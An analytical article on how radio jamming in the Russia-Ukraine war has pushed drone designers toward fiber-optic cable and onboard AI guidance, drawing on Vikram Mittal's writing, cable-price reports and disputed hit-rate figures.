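# Vikram Mittal on Electronic Warfare as a Driver of Drone Autonomy

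## Mittal's argument and how jamming breaks a drone's radio link

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's electronic systems, and the defense against such use. It is almost as old as military radio. Jamming was first used in combat during the Russo-Japanese War, when a Russian operator transmitted over the signals that corrected Japanese naval gunfire, according to the survey *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues, 2025). In the war between Russia and Ukraine, small drones have become one of the main targets of electronic warfare. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and analysts at OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, expected it to produce more than 4.5 million in 2025, including over 2 million FPV ("first-person view") drones, small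 aircraft that pilots steer by watching the feed from an onboard camera.

Pilots control most of these drones by radio, so both armies work hard to attack the radio link. These attacks may also be changing the drones, since a pilot who cannot rely on the link wants a drone that can get its guidance from another source. Vikram Mittal, an engineer who writes about defense for Forbes, has followed this contest as both a journalist and an academic.

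Mittal is an associate professor at the United States Military Academy at West Point, where he directs the systems engineering program. According to his West Point profile, *Dr Vik Mittal*, he holds a doctorate in mechanical engineering from MIT and previously worked in the vehicles and robotics group of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. He has taught combat modeling and decision analysis, researches combat simulation and robotics, and has contributed to Forbes since 2020. He is a combat veteran and a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve.

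### The argument as a chain

Mittal's argument starts with small drones' dependence on radio. Jamming drowns a radio signal in stronger noise so that the receiver cannot decode it, and spoofing feeds the receiver a false signal that it treats as real. Both make that dependence a liability, so designers replace the radio with either a thin glass cable that the drone unspools behind it or onboard AI that handles the last part of the mission.

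Mittal's own published words cover the chain of argument as far as fiber-optic cable. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* digest of January 2025, which summarized one of his articles, reported that both armies were losing thousands of drones a month to jamming and shootdowns, and that both had recently begun flying "jam-proof" fiber-optic drones. Mittal called the exchange "the cat-and-mouse game of drone and counter-drone technology." That phrase is a little weaker than the chain, because a cat-and-mouse game can continue indefinitely with better radios and better jammers, whereas the chain leads away from radio altogether.

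He had earlier approached the same contest from the defender's side in Aguilar, Carpenter and colleagues' *Evaluating Different Power Solutions for Medium Caliber, Counter-Drone Rounds* (2023), a study he co-wrote on batteries for a 30-millimeter anti-drone round. The five engineers divided counter-drone weapons into kinetic ones, which physically hit the drone, and non-kinetic ones, which rely on jamming, hacking or directed energy. They judged that drones had "increasingly better defenses" against the non-kinetic weapons but little defense against a round that can destroy them with one shot. They concluded that if jamming is becoming less effective, an army should be able to shoot drones down. That fits the chain, though the study does not explain how drones were getting better at surviving jamming, and AI plays no part in its argument.

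Much of the evidence for the last step comes from sources other than Mittal. In *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025), Ukrainska Pravda reported that the Ukrainian military had once thought fiber-optic drones unnecessary but changed its mind as electronic warfare advanced. This is direct evidence of motive, since the buyer gave the reason. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) attributed pilots' growing reliance on onboard AI software to the spread of jammers along the front. One pilot said of a 20-kilometer strike on what looked like a Russian tank, "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

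Armies have more varied reasons for adopting AI than for adopting fiber-optic cable. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, lists getting around jamming as one possible benefit of AI, along with reducing the need for human operators, helping to identify targets and speeding up decisions. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, the stated purpose of Ukraine's program is to reduce soldiers' direct involvement while making its forces more effective. An army with too few soldiers would want that even without jamming. Fiber-optic drones still need pilots, so a shortage of pilots can't explain their spread, which makes it clearer evidence of the effect of jamming.

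### Commands, video and satellite navigation

A small drone may use three separate radio signals. The control link consists of the pilot's commands to the drone and the video it sends back. Some drones also use signals from navigation satellites to work out where they are. Electronic warfare affects each signal differently.

When a jammer drowns out the commands, the drone does whatever its makers programmed it to do in that case. It may hover, land, try to fly home or drop. Ukrainian engineers have become good at preventing this. *Eyewitness to war*, military analyst Paul Schwennesen's report on his January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop, describes control radios that warn the pilot of jamming, change channels automatically and carry spare receivers. Schwennesen judged them remarkably resistant to Russian jamming.

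Video is the weaker half of the link. An FPV pilot steers by the picture, so once the screen fills with static, the drone is nearly useless even if it still responds to every command. One engineer told Schwennesen that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot and had no interest in taking over the drone. Most FPV drones send analog video, which takes up a wide band at fairly high power, so it is easy to find and overpower. Crews keep using it because it is cheap and has a shorter delay than digital video. A delay of 20 milliseconds instead of 100 can decide whether an attack succeeds.

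Sources disagree about whether analog video is more vulnerable to jamming. *West Point Cadets Research Encrypting, Decoding Drone Feeds* (West Point Association of Graduates, 2026) describes analog cameras as less affected. Both accounts may be right about different things. An analog picture usually degrades gradually, so a practiced pilot can fly through some static, while a digital picture tends to hold up well and then freeze. But Schwennesen's account comes from people who build these drones for combat, and they treat video as the bottleneck.

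Earlier in the war, the threat to the command signal looked worse. The Kyiv Independent cited research by the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense think tank, which found one large Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometers of front. One type, the Shipovnik-Aero, could take control of a drone at a range of 10 kilometers and locate its operator to within a meter, close enough to direct artillery. Schwennesen found that by 2026 the Russians were far better at jamming signals with noise than at deception. Armies have a reason to get rid of the radio even where the link still works, because transmitting to the drone also reveals the operator's location.

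Satellite navigation signals are the easiest to disturb because they come from far away and arrive faint. A jammer masks them, while a spoofer imitates them so that the drone calculates a false position and steers by it. In some cases this lets the attacker redirect and steal the drone, as Yu and colleagues explain. Many short-range FPV drones have no satellite receiver, so satellite spoofing doesn't affect them. Their pilots know the ground and navigate by eye, according to Schwennesen. Larger drones that fly further do need position data, and their crews combine several imperfect remedies, such as radio beacons on the ground and antennas that filter out false signals.

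Jamming therefore affects FPV drones mainly through the control link, especially the video, and autonomous software can help by finishing an attack after the picture is lost. For long-range drones, the main problem is navigation, which calls for software that can find the way without satellites.

### Why the link fails close to the target

Where along the flight the link breaks is mostly a matter of distance. In open space a radio signal spreads out over an ever larger sphere, so its strength falls with the square of the distance traveled. Doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. The drone's receiver picks up both the pilot's signal and the jammer's noise, and what counts is the ratio of the two. If the antennas are equal and both transmitters fill the same band of frequencies, the ratio of jamming to signal is

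J/S = (Pj/Pt) × (dt/dj)²

where Pj and Pt are the powers of the jammer and the pilot's transmitter, and dj and dt are their distances from the drone. Engineers usually express the result in decibels (dB), a scale on which 0 dB means equal strength and every 10 dB means another factor of ten.

Suppose a pilot has a 1-watt transmitter and a 10-watt jammer stands beside the target, 5 kilometers away. The drone flies straight from the pilot to the target. After 1 kilometer, it is still 4 kilometers from the jammer, and the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the drone is 10 × (1/4)², or about 0.6, so the pilot's signal is stronger despite the weaker transmitter. After 4.5 kilometers, the drone is only 500 meters from the jammer, and the ratio is 10 × (4.5/0.5)², or 810.

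The same formula works for the video, except that the drone now transmits, the receiver is with the pilot, and the jammer is always 5 kilometers from the receiver. The last column is based on the drone also transmitting at 1 watt.

| Drone's distance from pilot | Drone's distance from jammer | J/S for commands, at the drone | J/S for video, at the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 4 km | 0.6 (−2 dB) | 0.4 (−4 dB) |
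| 2.5 km | 2.5 km | 10 (10 dB) | 2.5 (4 dB) |
| 4 km | 1 km | 160 (22 dB) | 6.4 (8 dB) |
| 4.5 km | 0.5 km | 810 (29 dB) | 8.1 (9 dB) |

For the commands, noise and signal are equally strong when the drone is only about 1.2 kilometers from the pilot. Beyond that the noise is stronger, and its ratio to the signal grows fastest near the target. Even if the pilot matched the jammer's 10 watts, the noise would still be 81 times as strong as the signal at 4.5 kilometers, and the pilot would be easier to find. So the link tends to fail in the last few hundred meters before a defended target, when the pilot most needs it. This is a good reason to automate that stretch first. A pilot can usually still fly the drone most of the way and pick out the target, so the software only has to cover the part where the link is likely to be gone.

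The numbers in the table are too simplified to match a real battlefield. They imply that the commands are far more vulnerable than the video, while Schwennesen found the reverse. Much of the difference comes from frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch together between many channels. A jammer that cannot follow the switches has to spread its power over all the channels. With 100 channels, only a hundredth of the jammer's power lands on the one in use, and the ratio of 810 drops to about 8. Frequency hopping works well for commands because they are short messages. Video is a continuous stream that needs a wide band all the time, so it has less room to hop.

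Relays also change the geometry. If a second drone passes on the commands from 1 kilometer away, the ratio at the same spot near the target falls from 810 to 40. A hill may shield the drone from the jammer, but it may also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives toward the ground. Because the link can break this way with no jammer nearby, software for the final approach would be useful even in a war without electronic warfare.

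### Drone losses and vehicle losses

Broken radio links push designers toward new drones only if losing drones hurts an army. Mittal and Goetz (2025) tested something close to this in *A quantitative analysis of the effects of drone and counter-drone systems*, published in Defense & Security Analysis. They used data from Oryx, a project that catalogs destroyed and captured equipment from photographs and video. They compared each side's drone losses with losses of ground combat vehicles and found a significant correlation. As a side lost more drones, it became less effective at knocking out enemy vehicles. They then examined what drones and counter-drone systems had been doing in particular weeks of the war.

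One plausible explanation for the correlation is that drones find targets and guide fire onto them, so an army that loses its drones has more trouble hitting vehicles. But the correlation could also arise because a well-equipped, well-organized defender both brings down more drones and protects its vehicles better. It could also reflect how losses are recorded. Oryx counts only what someone has photographed or filmed, and much of the filming in this war is done from drones, so a side with fewer drones in the air may destroy just as many vehicles but have less footage of them.

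Oryx's records don't separate drones lost to jamming from those shot down, either. Its list of Ukrainian losses, Janovsky, naalsio26 and colleagues' *Attack on Europe* (2022), marks each item as destroyed, damaged, abandoned or captured and gives no cause. By June 2026 it included 552 reconnaissance drones, of which 339 were destroyed and 212 captured. Some of the captured drones presumably came down after losing their radio link, but one with an empty battery or a failed motor would look the same in a photograph.

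The records also leave out most of the drones that matter to the argument. Janovsky and colleagues exclude civilian-grade drones and loitering munitions, which are weapons that fly around until they find a target to crash into. The companion list of Russian losses, Oryx's *Attack on Europe* (2022), also omits loitering munitions, as well as decoy drones. Expendable FPV drones are therefore largely missing from the records. The drones that are listed are mostly purpose-built reconnaissance aircraft, such as the Ukrainian A1-SM Fury, with 145 recorded losses. Mittal and Goetz's correlation therefore concerns losses of reconnaissance drones, and it is little evidence about FPV drones that never reach a target.

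Ukraine's defense ministry reports far higher Russian drone losses than Oryx does. The ministry once claimed 3,092 drones downed when Oryx had confirmed 232, as Shephard Media reported in *Over 3,000 Russian drones destroyed to date, claims Ukrainian MoD*. By August 2026 the ministry was claiming more than 260,000 neutralized since January, according to UK Defence Journal's *Ukraine says 260,000 Russian drones neutralised this year* (2026). A government at war has good reason to count generously, and the ministry's categories are wider than Oryx's, but no reasonable discount closes the gap. Oryx also stopped its regular updates in October 2023, although several members have kept recording, as United24 Media noted in *Russia's equipment losses in Ukraine surpass 20,000 units* (2025). Uneven recording makes week-to-week comparisons especially difficult.

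David Hambling, another *Forbes* writer, reported that jamming brings down "at least half" of FPV drones before they reach the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* digest of March 2025. This is an estimate from the field that readers cannot check against a count. If it is roughly right, an army has to launch two radio-controlled drones for every one that arrives, so a drone that jamming cannot stop would be worth up to twice the price.

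## Fiber-optic drones as a way around jamming

The glass fiber that replaces the radio link is about as thick as a human hair. It unwinds from a spool on the drone, while the other end stays connected to the pilot's control station. Commands travel to the drone as pulses of light, and video comes back the same way.

The light stays inside the glass, so a jammer's noise cannot enter the link, however close the drone gets to the jammer. The fiber also absorbs little of the light. At a typical loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometer, about 40 percent of the light remains after 20 kilometers, and the trip takes a ten-thousandth of a second. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* lists the fast, low-delay connection among the design's main advantages.

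The cable also helps when a hill or forest, rather than a jammer, blocks the radio signal during the final dive. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells AI guidance for drones, said in a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, *The Autonomous Drone Tech Stack & Economics of Drones*, that the pilot of a radio-controlled drone may lose the picture for the last 20 to 60 meters. A cable needs no line of sight, so the pilot can see the target and correct the drone's course until impact. Euromaidan Press (2025) reported that one fiber-optic drone maneuvered into a shelter and destroyed it, though everyone survived. The cable also keeps the crew from revealing its position through radio transmissions.

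Russia and Ukraine both first used fiber-optic drones in late 2023, according to Kyiv Post's *Price of Chinese Fiber-Optic Cable Doubles as Russia Doubles Down on Drones*. Russia was the first to use them in large numbers. The Atlantic Council traces their spread along the front to the fighting in Russia's Kursk region. It also reports that Ukraine started to catch up in 2025 and approved more than 80 of its own designs within months.

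### Weight, range and broken cable

The main drawback is weight. According to Azhnyuk, the spool weighs about 800 grams and every 10 kilometers of fiber adds roughly a kilogram, so 20 kilometers of fiber and its spool weigh nearly 3 kilograms. Carrying that weight requires a larger drone, which turns more slowly and has only 1 or 2 kilograms of capacity left for explosives.

The weight limits range too. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's fiber-optic drones dodge jamming, but Ukraine hunts them with infrared* gave ranges of 2 kilometers for the smallest models and 20 for the largest. Azhnyuk put the limit at around 30, while ordinary radio-controlled drones often hit targets 30 to 40 kilometers away. Azhnyuk sells a rival technology, and some fiber-optic drones have gone further. Kyiv Post reported tanks destroyed 40 kilometers from the operator, and an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones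 reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) mentioned cables of up to 50 kilometers. At the weight per kilometer Azhnyuk gave, 50 kilometers of fiber weighs 5 kilograms without the spool, so such flights are probably close to the limit for a small drone.

Obstacles, bad weather and enemy soldiers can also sever the cable, as one maker of drone detectors pointed out in Euromaidan Press' *In the age of drone warfare, early detection grows ever more urgent* (2026). An engineer who works with Ukrainian forces recommended that anyone who spots a cable in time cut it with scissors or a knife. In September 2025, military bloggers on both sides described a 150-meter fence of spinning barbed wire meant to catch and cut cables, according to 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026). It is unclear how often the fence works.

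Because each manufacturer had its own control system, operators carried three to five of them, which left less time for missions. Ukraine has since introduced a universal control station, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). Nobody collects the cable after a flight, so it now litters large areas of Ukrainian farmland and forest.

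### Mittal's column and the Kara Dag detector

Soldiers at the front often rely on detectors that pick up a drone's radio signals and warn them to take cover. These detectors don't work on fiber-optic drones, and Mittal's January 2025 *Forbes* column was about what might replace them. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of the column, Mittal pointed out that fiber-optic drones are louder than ordinary ones, because their propellers have to work harder to lift the spool, and that the cable reflects infrared, though it is hard to see in visible light.

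The Ukrainian company Kara Dag was designing a system to detect fiber-optic drones by both sound and reflected light. Directional microphones would pick up the noise of the propellers, while infrared lasers would sweep the sky with a diffuse beam and infrared cameras would detect reflections from the cable. Russia's radio-electronics ministry had asked the Russian defense industry for something similar.

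Kara Dag does not seem to have brought the system into use. HackSignal's *Tech Company Develops Novel Detection System for Russia's Unjammable Fiber-Optic Drones* reported that it was in laboratory tests, with combat trials a month away and plans to build several thousand units a month, but the article gives no sources and is weak evidence. The company's main military product turned out to be the Obriy, a wearable radio detector with a range of up to 4 kilometers, according to Cowan's *Ukraine conflict*. In 2025 Kara Dag told FW MAG that the Obriy series was also designed to identify fiber-optic drones. But in a Euromaidan Press profile in May 2026, its co-founder, Andriy Poberezhniuk, called these drones "very hard to detect" and described sound and visual detection as future additions. Euromaidan Press produced the profile in cooperation with the company, which would surely have mentioned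 a working system.

Other companies have made more use of the drones' sound. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Acoustic Detector for FPV Drones* describes a sensor from the Ukrainian firm ZVOOK that listens for fiber-optic drones and has a stated range of 150 to 450 meters. The maker of another acoustic system, FENEK, also promotes it for detecting fiber-optic drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian FENEK Acoustic Systems Now Capable of Detecting Cruise Missiles*. Mittal was right that noise would be useful, but the range is short. Against a drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour, ZVOOK's sensor gives between 5 and 16 seconds of warning, while a radio detector with a 4-kilometer range gives more than two minutes if the drone transmits.

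Soldiers who hear the drone in time still have to stop it physically. In August 2025 Euromaidan Press found no countermeasure that armies could use on a large scale. Shotguns worked fairly well, but automated gun turrets were expensive and needed people to supply and maintain them. Mittal and his co-authors had a similar situation in mind in their 2023 study of anti-drone rounds.

### The price of cable

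For the first two years the cable was cheap. Azhnyuk said the price then rose within a few months in early 2026 from about $4 per kilometer to $32, raising the cost of 20 kilometers from about $80 to $640. Azhnyuk benefits if buyers think cable is too expensive, so these figures need checking.

Oleksiy Babenko, the head of a drone manufacturer, gave a slightly lower figure in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. But Babenko is not an independent source, because Azhnyuk calls him a friend and Babenko's company uses The Fourth Law's software. DroneXL (2026) provides better support, as it found suppliers quoting $33 to $35 in March for a grade of fiber used in drones. A Ukrainian soldier, Dimko Zhluktenko, wrote in May that the price of a 50-kilometer spool had risen from $300 to $2,500. Later in the year, Konstantin Nikolaev's *Стало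 известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Vesti, cited the *Financial Times* for a rise from $4 to $30.

| Source of the price | Before, per km | 2026, per km | 20 km in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azhnyuk, in Latent Space | $4 | $32 | $640 |
| Babenko, in Militarnyi | $4–5 | $20–30 | $400–600 |
| Suppliers, in DroneXL | not given | $33–35 | $660–700 |
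| Zhluktenko, in 404 Media (finished spool) | $6 | $50 | $1,000 |
| *Financial Times*, via Nikolaev | $4 | $30 | $600 |

Azhnyuk's figure therefore looks about right for buyers in Ukraine. Chinese wholesale prices were much lower, at $5.83 per kilometer in January 2026, but that was for standard telecom-grade fiber and before most of the increase. Ukraine's defense ministry said more cautiously that prices had changed by a factor of two to six.

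Data centers are a large part of the reason for the fiber shortage. They accounted for less than 5 percent of world demand in 2024 and may reach 30 percent by 2027, according to the American Ceramic Society, and the big Chinese manufacturers have orders booked into early 2027. The war adds to the shortage. Ukrainian drones knocked out Russia's only optical fiber plant in the spring of 2025, so both armies now buy mostly from China. The Insider's *Russian imports of optical fiber used to control drones jumped tenfold* put Russia's consumption in 2025 at 60 million kilometers, a tenth of world output, while Kyiv Post gave 50 to 60 million for the two countries together. The joint total is more plausible for drones, as the Russian figure may well include ordinary telecom cable.

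The case for buying cable now depends on how many radio-controlled drones jamming stops. Suppose each drone costs $500, roughly Azhnyuk's figure. If half get through, each arrival costs $1,000, so an army can spend up to $500 on cable for a drone that always arrives. That buys 125 kilometers at the old price of $4 per kilometer, far more than a small drone can lift, but less than 16 at the new price of $32. If only one in five gets through, the army can spend $2,000 on cable, enough for about 62 kilometers at the new price. This estimate leaves out broken cables and the cost of a larger drone, but it suggests that cable is still worth buying where jamming is heavy, though it has become hard to justify elsewhere.

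AI guidance compares better with fiber-optic cable on cost than it did in 2025. Azhnyuk said that the parts for his company's fully autonomous systems cost hundreds of dollars, though buyers would pay more for the finished product. If a guidance module sold for $300, cable at $4 per kilometer would have been cheaper at any practical range. At $32 per kilometer, the two cost the same at a little over 9 kilometers. However, a module that steers only the last few hundred meters leaves the drone dependent on radio for the rest of the flight, while cable carries the signal the whole way.

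The high price of fiber has also made satellite links attractive. Babenko calculated that 35 kilometers of fiber cost about $700, while a terminal for the Starlink satellite internet service cost around $420. "It's cheaper to install Starlink and not bother," he said. Roy Gardiner, an analyst with the group Defense Tech for Ukraine, told 404 Media that Ukraine was using Starlink on more of its attack drones and that jamming it was impractical for Russia. An army can therefore respond to jamming by using a radio link that is harder to jam, without cable or AI.

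### Cable and AI since 2025

Both armies had tried AI before they came to depend on cable. Russia began using drones with machine vision, software that recognizes a target in the camera image and follows it, in the second half of 2023, and Ukraine demonstrated its own in March 2024. Both armies had trouble with these drones at the front, and by June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that they had turned to scaling up fiber-optic drones instead. One Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called the technology "raw." Cable was simple, and armies had used wire-guided weapons for decades.

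"Pivoted" may be a little strong for Russia. The institute also reported that Russian developers worked on cable and machine vision in parallel, probably because they did not want to wait for the software to mature. The episode still weakens the claim that jamming necessarily leads to AI, because jamming gave both armies a reason to replace an ordinary radio link, and they chose the replacement that was ready and cheap.

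That was in mid-2025, when cable still cost a few dollars per kilometer and the software had a year and a half less development behind it. Zhluktenko wrote in May 2026 that fiber was in use "not as much as it used to be," but most of the other evidence from that year suggests that AI is not displacing cable. Ukraine's defense ministry bought 374,000 fiber-optic drones through its central procurement agency in 2025. By April, it had received more than 92 percent of that number in 2026, a pace that would bring the year's deliveries to more than a million. In September, months after the price of cable had jumped, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fiber-optic drones had gone from about a fifth of the drones in use in Ukraine's National Guard to 70 percent.

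The National Guard is probably not typical. Azhnyuk said Ukraine's 2026 target was 7 million FPV drones, and a million fiber-optic ones would be about 15 percent of that. Tech Trenches' *Silicon Valley Eats the War*, a newsletter and not a strong source, gives the same share for Ukraine's drones as a whole. The researcher Rob Lee found that up to half of the FPV drones in some Russian units used fiber. Fiber may therefore be standard in some units while remaining a minority choice across the army.

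Supply could still limit the use of fiber-optic drones. In November 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer BlueBird Tech reported a tenfold rise in fiber prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers trigger fiber optic cable shortage, squeezing Ukrainian drone operations*. Gardiner expects work on at least partial autonomy to speed up as fiber becomes harder to get. If so, the data center boom, like jamming, will have pushed drones toward AI. For now, demand for cable is still growing. According to the *Financial Times* forecast that Nikolaev cited, drone makers will need up to 146 million kilometers of fiber by the end of 2026, 155 percent more than a year earlier.

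An army can use fiber-optic cable and AI together, even on the same drone. Azhnyuk described them as having different purposes, since cable protects the link to the pilot while AI replaces the pilot. AI could in principle fly hundreds of fiber-optic drones that would otherwise each need a pilot.

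## Onboard AI for navigation and the final approach

Onboard guidance software uses the drone's own camera, so it doesn't need an incoming signal that could be jammed. It can do three jobs. The easiest is target lock, which follows an object in the camera image after the pilot selects it. Terminal guidance steers the drone into that object. The hardest is autonomous navigation, which gets the drone to the target area without satellite signals.

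None of these jobs includes choosing a target, which requires automatic target recognition, software that finds objects in the image and classifies them, for example as a truck or a tank. Manufacturers often sell recognition in the same module as these other functions, and journalists tend to call all of it AI. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard used a more exact term for the current stage, "task-level autonomy."

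### Target lock

The pilot still does much of the work. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an FPV drone that carries The Fourth Law's guidance module. The pilot flew it by hand toward an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, selected the car and waited for a red flash on the monitor, which meant the software had locked on. The pilot then let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The module takes over for the last 500 meters.

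Tracking software generally stores the selected patch of the image and searches each new frame for the closest match. Because the object looks larger and changes shape as the drone approaches, the software keeps updating the stored picture. If a tree or a puff of smoke briefly covers the vehicle, the software may start storing the obstacle instead and track the wrong object.

Something similar may have happened to a Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition, in footage published in January 2024. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Lancet locked onto an armored vehicle but veered off at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. The cause isn't clear from the video. By March 2025, according to Euromaidan Press, David Hambling thought the Lancet's lock problems "now seem to have been solved" and estimated that about a third of attacks used target lock.

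Locks also fail when the target is hard to see. "Michael," who commands the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit, told Hambling that the software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from the background, and that this was especially difficult in summer. Soldiers in woodland were also hard to lock onto.

Cheap cameras make targets harder to recognize at a distance. At 500 meters, a camera with 640 pixels across and a 90-degree field of view captures a strip 1,000 meters wide. Each pixel covers about 1.6 meters, so a 7-meter tank seen from the side fills four or five pixels. At 100 meters it fills about 22. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer complained that FPV cameras could not recognize targets at 500 meters, which is consistent with this arithmetic. A narrower lens enlarges the target but shows the pilot less of the surroundings, and better sensors, especially thermal ones,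 are expensive.

Recognition is harder than following because the software has to find the object without a person pointing to it. CSIS reported in 2025 that recognition ranges had grown from 300 meters to an average of 1 kilometer in combat, and 2 kilometers in the best conditions. This seems to conflict with the manufacturer's complaint, unless the longer ranges come from larger drones with better cameras. An engineer at The Fourth Law told the news site WhoWhatWhy in 2025 that the company's system could tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart. But an officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press anonymously that software trained on plenty of footage of Russian tanks "still misses quite a lot of stuff that people are able to see."

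### Terminal guidance

Once the software has locked onto a vehicle, it can steer by the vehicle's position in the image. If the vehicle drifts away from the center, the drone turns to re-center it. Terminal guidance can therefore make up for the loss of the control link. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers 500 meters in 18 seconds.

Those 18 seconds matter most when the jammer is near the target. In the summer of 2024, however, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said Russia had placed its jammers along the front line, so pilots had trouble keeping the connection from launch, according to the Institute for the Study of War. A drone that goes down in the first few kilometers cannot use its terminal guidance. The manufacturer who complained about cameras in May 2025 had the same difficulty getting quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, within range of a target. The manufacturer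 said terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones that flew longer distances, though homing on moving targets remained a problem.

Steering can also fail when the lock holds. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which describes a US-made attack drone and relies heavily on Russian examinations of wreckage, mentions misses in which the drone's automatic dive did not account for small obstacles or could not turn tightly enough. Such software also tends to aim at the vehicle as a whole, while a good pilot picks the spot where a hit will do the most damage.

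In November 2025, a pilot described to Reuters one successful 20-kilometer strike guided by AI, but the account includes no count of failed attempts. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* (2025) also recounts the strike and reports that people in the industry found that performance varied with battlefield conditions and the systems often needed fine-tuning.

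### Autonomous navigation

Long-range drones lose satellite navigation well before they lose sight of a target, and a camera can replace it in two main ways. One is to measure how the ground moves from frame to frame, combine that with data from motion sensors, and add up the distance traveled. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter did this on Mars, which has no navigation satellites, and The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that drones with similar navigation are nicknamed "Martians." Small errors add up, however, so an error of 1 percent puts a drone 1.5 kilometers off after 150 kilometers.

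The other way is to compare the camera image with stored pictures of the terrain. A good match gives the drone's actual position and removes the accumulated error. Noah Sylvia, an analyst at RUSI, explained in CNN's *Ukraine's AI-enabled drones are trying to disrupt Russia's energy industry* (2024) that developers train a model to identify the geography and the target, then put it on a chip in the drone. Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone whose developers announced serial production in May 2025, reportedly also relies on stored maps and image recognition.

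Before launch, the crew supplies the route and maps. In flight, the software calculates the drone's position from images and sensor readings, and the autopilot uses that position to correct the course. Terrain matching fails when the ground no longer resembles the map, as after heavy snow, or when there is little to match, as over water or at night. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes terrain-matching systems for Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that the matching was only "one piece of 35 other things that need to work well."

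Navigation is technically the hardest of these jobs, but it was in combat use early because the drones that need it most attack targets like oil refineries. A refinery is large and doesn't move, so a person can choose it days in advance and the drone only has to reach it, whereas a truck on a road has to be found first.

### What the hit rates measure

In early 2025, developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate for their AI drones, the figure that appears most often in this debate, and said the drones did better than human pilots. Michael's unit had tested such a system "a couple of times" with inconclusive results, and he said a skilled pilot with well-configured equipment could reach the same rate by hand.

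CSIS gave a much larger improvement, from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, and attributed it to autonomous navigation, which it takes to include the final approach. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in the answer. The analyst Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reported a rise from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent but did not explain how the figures were measured.

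| Who gave the rate | Without AI | With AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, in Euromaidan Press | not given | 80% | developers' own claim |
| Michael, in Euromaidan Press | about 80% for a skilled pilot | inconclusive | a couple of unit tests |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | interviews |
| Kirichenko | 30–50% | about 80% | no method given |

No one has described a controlled trial behind these numbers, with the same crews attacking similar targets under similar jamming with the software on and off. The success rates with AI roughly agree, but the rates without it range from 10 to 80 percent, and the benefit depends on that baseline. CSIS wrote that AI made strikes three to four times more likely to succeed, which fits a baseline of 20 percent. With a baseline of 10 percent, the increase would be at least sevenfold.

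The definition of a hit may also differ. CSIS noted that precision was "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a reasonable radius rather than on a particular point. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identified Russian vehicles with more than 80 percent certainty, but that figure measures recognition, not how often drones hit their targets.

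Whether the software is worth its price also depends on the baseline hit rate. For example, if a $300 guidance module raises a $500 drone's hit rate from 15 to 75 percent, the cost per hit falls from about $3,300 to $1,070. With Kirichenko's figures and a 40 percent baseline, it falls from $1,250 to $1,000. For a pilot who already hits 80 percent of the time, the module raises the cost from $625 to $1,000. So the software probably helps most when average pilots face heavy jamming. CSIS also found that learning to use the autonomous functions took between half an hour and a day, a considerable advantage for an army that keeps losing experienced pilots.

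Very cheap modules would change the cost calculation for onboard AI. Kirichenko quoted the head of a Ukrainian charity who said that AI targeting could cost as little as $25 per drone. But another developer told Kirichenko that poorly trained build-your-own kits had reached the front in large numbers in 2024 and quickly failed.

### The Hornet and the move to larger numbers

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army had used AI drones at scale. Purchasing figures supported that conclusion. Ukraine ordered its first 3,000 drones with machine vision in November 2024, and CSIS put that year's planned purchases of AI-enhanced drones at 10,000, about half a percent of the drones Ukraine built.

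That judgment is now out of date for at least one class of drone. The Hornet is a small fixed-wing attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, which was founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The journalist David Axe reported in *More Of Ukraine's A.I. Drones Roam Deeper Into The Russian Logistical Zone* (2026) that in May 2026 Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps was flying so many Hornets that they sometimes crossed paths while hunting supply trucks up to 100 miles behind the front. A defense source told Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. If so, Ukraine used as many AI drones in one summer as it had planned to buy in 2024.

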